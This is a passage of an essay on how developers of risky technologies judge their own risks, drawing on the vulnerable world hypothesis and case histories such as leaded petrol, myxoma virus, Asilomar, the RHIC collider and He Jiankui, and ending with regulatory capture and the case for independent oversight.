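The model is too simple to estimate the risk of any real race. Its teams choose a safety level only once, and safety always slows them down. In reality, customers may prefer a safer product, and companies can agree on common rules or face laws that bind them all. But the model does show that the risk of disaster can be high even when no one is ignorant or reckless. In the model, each team knows exactly how likely a disaster is, dislikes the prospect, and cuts safety anyway because its rivals will.

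### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) considers how bad the results of such mechanisms could become. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks luck, not careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

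For example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists did not know this in advance.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely in this world, so many act from self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

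Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share, and output fell by about 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could cause devastation:

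| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Using the technology carries a hidden danger, and people proceed after ordinary checks | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange" matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do so | Whichever side launches its nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation |
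| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming reaches 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C |

Type 2b is an extreme case of external costs. Type 2a includes races, and Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could become a real example. Type 1 requires people who do mean harm, although someone with good intentions might publish the method they need.

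Bostrom defines Type 0 differently, as bad luck. The people involved would go ahead even if they cooperated perfectly, so changing their incentives through taxes, lawsuits or treaties would not help. An overseer could prevent such a disaster only by noticing a danger that the developers had missed.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

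### Are inventions random draws?

*A toy model for technological existential risk* applies to the urn the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If people have drawn n balls without a black one, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). If the next century brought as many inventions as all of history, the chance would be about one half. But Laplace's rule starts by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely, which implies that the first invention in history had a 50% chance of being devastating. A more sensible starting assumption gives a lower figure. Even so, a clean record offers less reassurance the more inventions lie ahead.

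Other critics reject the idea that inventions are drawn at random. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that if every draw is independent, earlier inventions cannot protect people from later ones, the way vaccines protect against disease. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that engineers develop technologies in understandable steps from neighbouring ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. He compares this with a mechanic who has no list of every part in a car but still knows which are likely to fail.

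Bostrom had already conceded part of this. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together with string, so that drawing one drags out others. These changes make foresight possible and the hypothesis less bleak, but they do not rule out a black ball.

Nielsen explains why a map might fail when people most need it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use its oxygen. The inhabitants would have had no reason to worry until chemists understood this, and after that anybody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that might sweep across the deserts.

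On that planet, recognising the danger takes the same knowledge as causing it, so a good map would also guide anyone who wanted to start the fire. Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself increase them in this way. Nielsen adds that a disaster can be easy to cause even if it has never happened by accident, because people who understand what they are looking for can find it far more efficiently than they would by chance.

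### Is the world growing more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology say that guns, germs, computer hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who helped propose the unilateralist's curse, reported in 2018 that he had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do, and that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar on an index of theoretical lethality.

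This is a good reply to people who say the trend is already visible. It is a weaker argument against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball would be a sudden jump that earlier data might not predict. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an experienced explosives expert, said the atomic bomb would never go off. The evidence about individuals also has little bearing on what states, companies and whole populations can do. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and no country had any before 1945.

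But if the absence of a trend does not count against the hypothesis, its supporters cannot cite the historical record for it either. They have to identify particular technologies that could be black balls and explain how they would cause harm. Hanson adds that policy based on unlikely extreme scenarios may go wrong, since people can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which stronger government causes the disaster.

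### Outside checks that are not overseers

A developer who recognises these mechanisms can hold back, but a rival may still go ahead. This is a reason for an outside check, and economists and philosophers have proposed several that need no independent body. Nielsen suggests that governments could tax technologies for their external costs, perhaps with an "AI danger tax". Armstrong and colleagues recommend that racing teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. To counter the unilateralist's curse, the countries able to act could vote among themselves.

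Shavell considered several remedies for firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do. A law can require them to insure, which works well if the insurer can observe how careful they are. If the insurer can't, insured firms may become less careful. A law can also require a minimum level of assets, but that shuts out some firms whose activities would be worthwhile. Safety regulation can require precautions directly, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands them, and it does not make firms pay for the harm that remains. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone.

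*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation better suits a given risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a vast and irreversible harm, the firm could not pay and might not exist by the time anybody sued, which favours regulation. However, the developers of a new technology usually know far more about it than any official, which favours liability.

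All of these checks need information that developers hold. A tax authority must estimate the harm, an insurer must see the precautions, and rivals who sign an agreement must be able to tell whether the others are keeping it. Someone therefore has to inspect the developers. A government department that wants the technology to succeed, an insurer with money at stake, or a competitor could do it, but none of these is both independent and impartial. The case for a body that is both depends on evidence that developers misjudge their own risks, and that outsiders with a stake in the result do too.

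## What has happened when developers judged their own risks?

Most of the evidence on whether developers misjudge their own risks comes from case histories. Five of them concern a fuel additive, a rabbit virus, a laboratory technique, a particle collider and edited human embryos. In all five, people who wanted to go ahead had a large say in judging whether it was safe. The cases differ in what those people knew, who checked their judgement, and how much of the result was permanent.

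### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and colleagues at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful cars. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the United States Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets.

*A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government archives to trace the official response to leaded petrol. One official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and advised the US Public Health Service to rely on industry for data. When the Surgeon General, the head of the Service, asked about health effects, Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had developed the fuel, replied that the question had received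 serious thought but that there were no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

General Motors knew that people would distrust a study of its own, so it paid the federal Bureau of Mines to do one. Their first agreement left the Bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, gained the right to approve them. Bureau staff kept the word "lead" out of internal letters in case newspapers saw them.

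In October 1924 five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others became severely ill. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel anyway.

The Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. This was close to independent oversight, and Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead poisoning who opposed the additive, welcomed it as great progress. In its seven-month investigation, the committee examined 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with factory workers exposed to lead dust. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use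 might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged the government to continue the research at public expense.

The government never paid for further studies. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for Ethyl, wrote that the industry should pay for them instead. Kehoe carried out the studies and reported no evidence of a hazard.

*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how the lead industry influenced the evidence about its own product. The industry was the main supporter of research on lead and health, and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. The great majority of studies before the early 1970s therefore favoured it. The new Environmental Protection Agency expected an independent report on airborne lead from a National Research Council panel in 1972. Several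 of the panel's members and contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries, so the agency did not rely on the report. Officials instead published seven questions and invited any scientist to answer. The replies led them to shift their case from lead in the air to the contaminated dirt and dust that children swallow.

Bridbord and Hanson drafted the resulting 1973 limit on lead in petrol, so they were defending their own work, but the outcome supports them. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%. Lead in food and paint was also falling, but in many countries blood lead levels closely followed the amount of lead in petrol.

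The rise in people's blood lead was therefore largely reversible, but much of the harm probably was not. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as young children, and that lead had cost the population about 824 million IQ points by 2015, or between two and three points per person. These figures come from a model of past exposure, not from tests of those people. In Duke University's *Lead exposure last century shrank IQ scores half Americans*, Reuben contrasts the damage with a shoulder injury that heals and calls it "an insult carried in the body". Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

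Oversight failed in this case because the industry controlled the research, and the independent committee had too little time and no way to make anyone follow up its warning. In defense of the 1925 decision, the evidence was ambiguous, and most public health experts at the conference opposed a ban without proof of harm. But Kovarik records in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that industry executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead.

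In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech. For most of the next half-century, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

### A virus on a French estate

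In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired doctor, wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his estate at Maillebois in north-western France. He obtained myxoma virus from a laboratory collection in Lausanne and injected two wild rabbits with it. The virus does little harm to its natural hosts in the Americas, but it kills most European rabbits that catch it for the first time, and Australians had recently begun using it to kill rabbits.

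Nobody reviewed Armand-Delille's plan to release myxoma virus on his estate. He had some reason to think the infection would stay local, since a wall surrounded the estate and earlier attempts to establish the virus in Europe had failed. But it spread across western Europe, and people who wanted fewer rabbits helped spread it. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* reports that strenuous efforts to stop it failed and that Britain's wild rabbit population fell by an estimated 99%. Farmers who bred rabbits for meat and fur also suffered. A French court fined Armand-Delille, but a retired forestry official later gave him a gold medal because foresters were glad to have fewer rabbits.

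Rabbit numbers partly recovered as resistant animals survived and milder strains of the virus became dominant, but the virus has persisted. In 2018 a new strain that infects hares appeared in Spain and sharply reduced the Iberian hare population, according to *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV*, which describes a later outbreak in Austria. Hares in Hungary have also been infected.

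This is an almost pure case of the unilateralist's curse, since one optimist made a decision for a whole continent. A modest rule allowing the Lausanne collection to send dangerous animal viruses only to approved laboratories might have stopped him. It might not have stopped someone else, because many landowners wanted the same thing.

### Asilomar and the case for self-regulation

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying dangerous genes might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA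 from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

Scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and partly lifted the ban. According to *CRISPR as agent*, they agreed on four levels of physical containment, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a body run by biologists, advised on guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

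Defenders of self-regulation often cite Asilomar, which is a natural comparison for the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. The scientists warned of the risks, paused their experiments before anyone was hurt, and kept to the pause. No recombinant organism has since caused an epidemic. But the experiments may have been safe all along, in which case there would have been no epidemic under different rules or with no rules at all. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but much weaker evidence that their restraint prevented a disaster.

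Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice in 1975, because few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and companies had hardly begun to build products on it. Even so, some researchers objected. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk".

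Outsiders did more of the regulating than is usually recognised. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents examined it, and the city then passed its own law. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local rules helped the biotechnology industry around Boston grow. That may be because a company that knows the rules can build a factory without fearing that local residents will shut it down.

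A binding law is also not enough if nobody checks compliance. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month after the meeting. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

### The collider and the bounds

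In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some readers wrote to *Scientific American*, afraid that it would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the ordinary matter around it into the same form. In the worst case, this would turn the whole Earth into a dense ball about a hundred metres across, though Wilczek thought that such a disaster was not plausible.

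Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. Before they had finished, another member, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the director had to answer an "absurd" safety question because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) recounts this and a parallel review by three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN was planning similar collisions, so a delay at Brookhaven might have helped it compete, but a finding that such collisions were dangerous would have threatened its own experiment. Both groups concluded that RHIC was safe.

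The theoretical case against a disaster was strong. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for one to happen. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) had to last, the collider had to be able to make one, and that strangelet had to have a negative charge, because atomic nuclei would repel a positive one. Experts considered each condition unlikely. Theory also suggested that RHIC was less likely to make strangelets than weaker machines that had already run.

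Both groups also argued from observation. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, compared with the roughly 2 × 10^11 gold collisions planned at RHIC. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should already have been destroyed. The Brookhaven group used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the risk, which is the largest risk the evidence allows. The CERN group calculated one from the rate at which stars explode. The true risk can be much smaller, or zero.

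In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, multiplied these bounds, which he gives for ten years of running, by the six billion people then alive. The bounds imply the following figures.

| Calculation | Largest risk the evidence allowed | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| CERN group, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
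| CERN group, if the Earth took up to a billion years to be destroyed | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions, revised report | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, first report | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

The first Brookhaven report described the bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson points out that the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

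Kent guesses that able physicists wrote this because they confused ruling out a near-certain disaster with ruling out an unlikely one. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^−10,000, or practically zero. The Moon still exists, so we can rule out near-certain disaster. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e^−1, or 37%, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

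The CERN group made a similar mistake when it wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Its upper bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 in 100 million over ten years, or 2 in a billion per year. Over 500 million years, the yearly bounds add up to 1, so the group had not ruled out a high probability of destruction.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group withdrew its claim. In its revised report, the group dropped the reassuring descriptions, declined to say how large a risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent considered this response adequate for a scientist but poor for the public. He understood that the government had approved the experiments partly because of the first report, and as far as he knew Brookhaven never asked for approval again. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version.

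Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent defended the calculation by arguing that most people would refuse to allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that a disaster that kills everyone is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Anyone who accepts both points should also refuse a 2 in 100 million risk of killing everyone. This does not mean that RHIC posed such a risk, and Kent did not claim that it did. He wrote that the risk was exactly zero if current theory is right. He argued only that the bounds were not reassuring by themselves, although both groups had at first presented them as reassuring.

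Kent also asked what bound would have been small enough. British guidelines on nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied consistently, that standard allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 10^15 of killing the whole world population. Counting the people who would never be born lowers the limit to about 1 in 10^22. Critics objected that such limits would halt useful research, or that a risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the risk from asteroids, which Kent put at about one in a billion a year. He replied that a natural danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. He conceded that the research's possible benefits count for something, since a discovery might one day save many lives. But no one at Brookhaven or CERN had made that argument, because they said there was no risk to justify.

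In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, had said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths. But the wartime study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere did not calculate a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had invented the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent found no sign that Compton ever corrected Buck's account.

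Kent asked that, for future experiments, people agree in advance on how small a risk must be, research on whether an experiment meets that limit begin long before it starts, and the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. RHIC met none of these requests. Johnson adds that American law gave nobody outside the laboratory an easy way to challenge the decision. Physicists with a stake in the experiments did catch some of each other's mistakes. The CERN group found a weakness in the argument from the Moon, and the Brookhaven group found one in the argument from exploding stars, though neither group changed its conclusion.

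RHIC began operating in 2000 and ran for about a quarter of a century without harming anyone, as the theory predicted. This record cannot show that the decision to run it was sound, because a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would also have run safely 9,999 times out of 10,000.

### A tiny risk is only as reliable as the calculation

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take this figure at face value, because it is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument might have a hidden flaw. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

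P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In one example, the calculated risk of catastrophe is about one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the calculated one. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, since nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

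A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all scrutinized papers as closely as leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

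The RHIC argument also had flaws. The CERN group's reasoning took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the reports had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected calculation gave a yearly risk below one in a trillion. This was lower than the earlier bound, so the flaw turned out not to matter, but nobody could have known that before checking. Kent made a mistake too, doubling the Brookhaven group's most cautious bound in his published paper. He corrected it in 2015 after Johnson couldn't reproduce the number.

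The disputed figure is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, since a mistake in a safety report does not make a disaster likely. A physicist could reply that even if the report on RHIC were wrong, a disaster would still require strangelets to exist, last, form in the collider and carry the right charge, so the second 1 in 1,000 is far too high. Ord and colleagues accept that this figure is the hardest to estimate. They made a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's later, more powerful collider. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume the risk was that low without an argument for it.

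Ord and colleagues say their reasoning would not forbid someone to drop a pencil, because there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to do so. The reasoning applies when someone has described a way the disaster could happen and the safety case rests on a very small probability. CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a figure that low.

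Several independent arguments are more reliable than one. Mangano and a colleague gave three for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a team of devil's advocates try to show that the danger is real. They also warn that people who set up a model with an answer in mind tend to reach it. This applies to both protesters who expect danger and advocates who expect safety, so replacing the developers with their opponents would not solve the problem.

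### He Jiankui's edited babies

By 2018 biologists had a voluntary rule for heritable genome editing, similar to the one made at Asilomar. An international summit in 2015 had concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, did so anyway. Twin girls had already been born when news of his project broke on 25 November 2018, and a third child was born later.

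He Jiankui wanted to protect the children from HIV, which their father carried, by disabling CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Some people naturally lack a particular stretch of 32 DNA letters in this gene, and those who inherit the deletion from both parents are highly resistant. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* explains that He made other changes to the gene instead of reproducing this deletion. Nobody knew how well those changes would work, and some strains of HIV do not use CCR5 at all. The experiment was also largely unnecessary because doctors could already stop a father from infecting his child. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* notes that experts said so immediately.

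Unlike the physicists at Brookhaven, He misjudged the basic science of his own experiment, according to the Chinese biologists Wang and Yang (2019). They found in *Gene-edited babies* that he lacked the necessary understanding of genetics, gene editing and basic medical ethics. An ethics committee should have caught this, but Chinese investigators concluded that He had forged the ethics approval. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and none of them stopped him. His links with companies and the institutional support he received are still unclear, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*.

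The organisers of a second summit, which opened in Hong Kong that same week, said in a statement that the risks were too great for clinical trials but that it was time to define a path towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that several prominent researchers then called for a moratorium, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of the editing method He used. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

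In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. That year, American start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to develop embryo editing against inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not start pregnancies unless its research showed the method was safe. Since 2015 a clause in annual spending laws has barred American regulators from considering applications for clinical trials of heritable editing, but a company could move to a country with weaker rules. By the end of 2025, the only publicly confirmed births from edited embryos were the three from He Jiankui's experiment. When the children are older, they will have to decide whether to risk passing on their edits.

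### Famous cases are not a random sample

These five cases show what can happen when developers judge their own risks, but not how often it happens. Historians remember leaded petrol, the myxoma release and He's experiment because they went wrong, and Asilomar and RHIC because people feared that something would go wrong. A chemist who correctly judged an additive safe in 1925 would have left no controversy to study.

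These cases are still enough to refute some general claims. The Brookhaven report shows that expertise does not always prevent elementary mistakes about catastrophic risk, and the contract with Ethyl shows that a government study is not automatically independent. But in two of the cases no harm followed, and in one of these the scientists imposed restrictions on themselves.

To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to list all decisions of one kind as people made them, such as every decision to introduce a fuel additive in the 1920s, and follow each one. The rate would probably look lower than these cases suggest. It would also miss harms that nobody had yet traced to their cause. For about fifty years, for example, doctors missed the effects of petrol lead on children without obvious symptoms. If a risky experiment had ended human life, nobody would be left to record it, so the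 historical record can include only experiments that humanity survived, however dangerous they were.

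## What makes an overseer independent, and does independence change its findings?

An overseer can be independent in some ways but not in others. The Bureau of Mines, for example, was part of the US government, but its study of leaded petrol was not independent.

| Part | What can go wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Developers choose examiners who are likely to agree with them | Brookhaven's director chose the physicists who judged whether its collider was safe |
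| Payment | The examiner needs the developer's money | General Motors paid for the Bureau's study |
| Access and expertise | The examiner sees too little, or relies on the industry's own experts | Several experts on a 1972 panel about airborne lead had ties to the oil and lead industries |
| Publication | The developer can delay, soften or suppress the findings | Ethyl could approve the Bureau's manuscripts |
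| Power to stop | Everyone can ignore the findings | The scientists who examined leaded petrol in 1925 asked for more research, and the government never paid for it |
| Protection of staff | People who find a problem keep quiet to save their jobs | Some Boeing engineers who checked aircraft for the government feared the consequences of reporting pressure |

These parts can conflict. The people who understand reactors best have often worked for companies that build or run them, so a regulator that refuses to hire such people may be independent but lack expertise. A company will show more to an examiner who promises secrecy, but the examiner then can't warn the public without breaking that promise. The same trade-off arises in outside tests of AI models.

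Few bodies have had as many of these features of independence as the commission that investigated the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), this was the first independent commission created by Japan's parliament, the Diet. Parliament appointed the ten members and told them to work "without bias for or against nuclear power". They could ask parliament to use its legal powers to obtain documents. They interviewed 1,167 people and broadcast all but the first of their 19 meetings. But they could only recommend changes, their work ended after about six months, and parliament did not appoint them until after the accident.

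### Why a regulator may serve the industry it regulates

Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In the best-known explanation, the economist George Stigler (1971) described regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians. Companies lack the government's power to force people to do things, so they want the government to use it to subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hamper rival products or fix prices. In return they can offer politicians campaign money, help with fundraising and jobs for party members. The public may lose more in total than the industry gains, but each person loses only a little, so few voters study the rules.

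Stigler's theory applies strongly to irreversible risks. A safety rule costs a few developers a great deal, and they know exactly how much, while its benefits are spread over millions of people, some not yet born. The theory therefore predicts that the rules will be too weak. It also predicts that established companies will sometimes welcome strict rules because a small newcomer may be unable to afford them, so a regulator who is strict with every company may still be serving the largest ones.

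It can be hard to tell a sincere warning from a self-interested one. In 2007 a Kenyan phone company launched M-Pesa, a service that lets people without bank accounts send money by mobile phone. Established banks objected that it was unsafe, according to *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019), a set of ten case studies by the research institute RAND Europe. The central bank had let M-Pesa operate under close watch instead of applying the full banking rules, and a 2009 audit found the service safe. The banks may have been worried about customers' money, but they also stood to gain if the central bank stopped a rival.

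Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A fiftieth-anniversary article in ProMarket puts this overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of his essay. His own evidence was thin. He found, for example, that American states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits for lorries where railway journeys were short and lorries competed more directly with trains. He took this as a sign that the railways had influenced the rules. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long railway journeys may have had fewer people for heavy lorries to endanger.

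Later events also went against the strong version of the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the rules that had protected airlines and trucking companies from competition. It also adopted environmental rules that industry had fought. Some officials would protect the public even at some cost to themselves. Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler himself conceded that large industries do not always get what they want. An inquiry therefore cannot assume capture and should look for it in each case.

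Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. A regulator may depend on a company for data, work alongside its engineers for years and hope for a job there later. Stigler saw no point in preaching to regulators who favoured the railways. He thought the way to change how a railway commission behaved was to change its political support and reward commissioners on some basis other than their services to the industry.

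### Separating promotion from safety

The most common reform moves safety regulation out of an agency that also promotes the technology. In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both jobs. According to *History*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, the AEC tried to protect the public without holding back the industry. During the 1960s more and more critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. Supporters had reason to agree, since a safety approval from an agency that promoted reactors would have reassured few people.

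President Gerald Ford signed the law dividing the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One took over research and development and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners were responsible only for safety. This removed what the NRC describes as a widely criticised conflict of interest.

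A new agency can keep the attitudes of the one it replaced. Many of the first staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came from the Atomic Energy Commission. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the presidential commission on the accident found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's work. Governments can also pressure an agency directly. In June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause.

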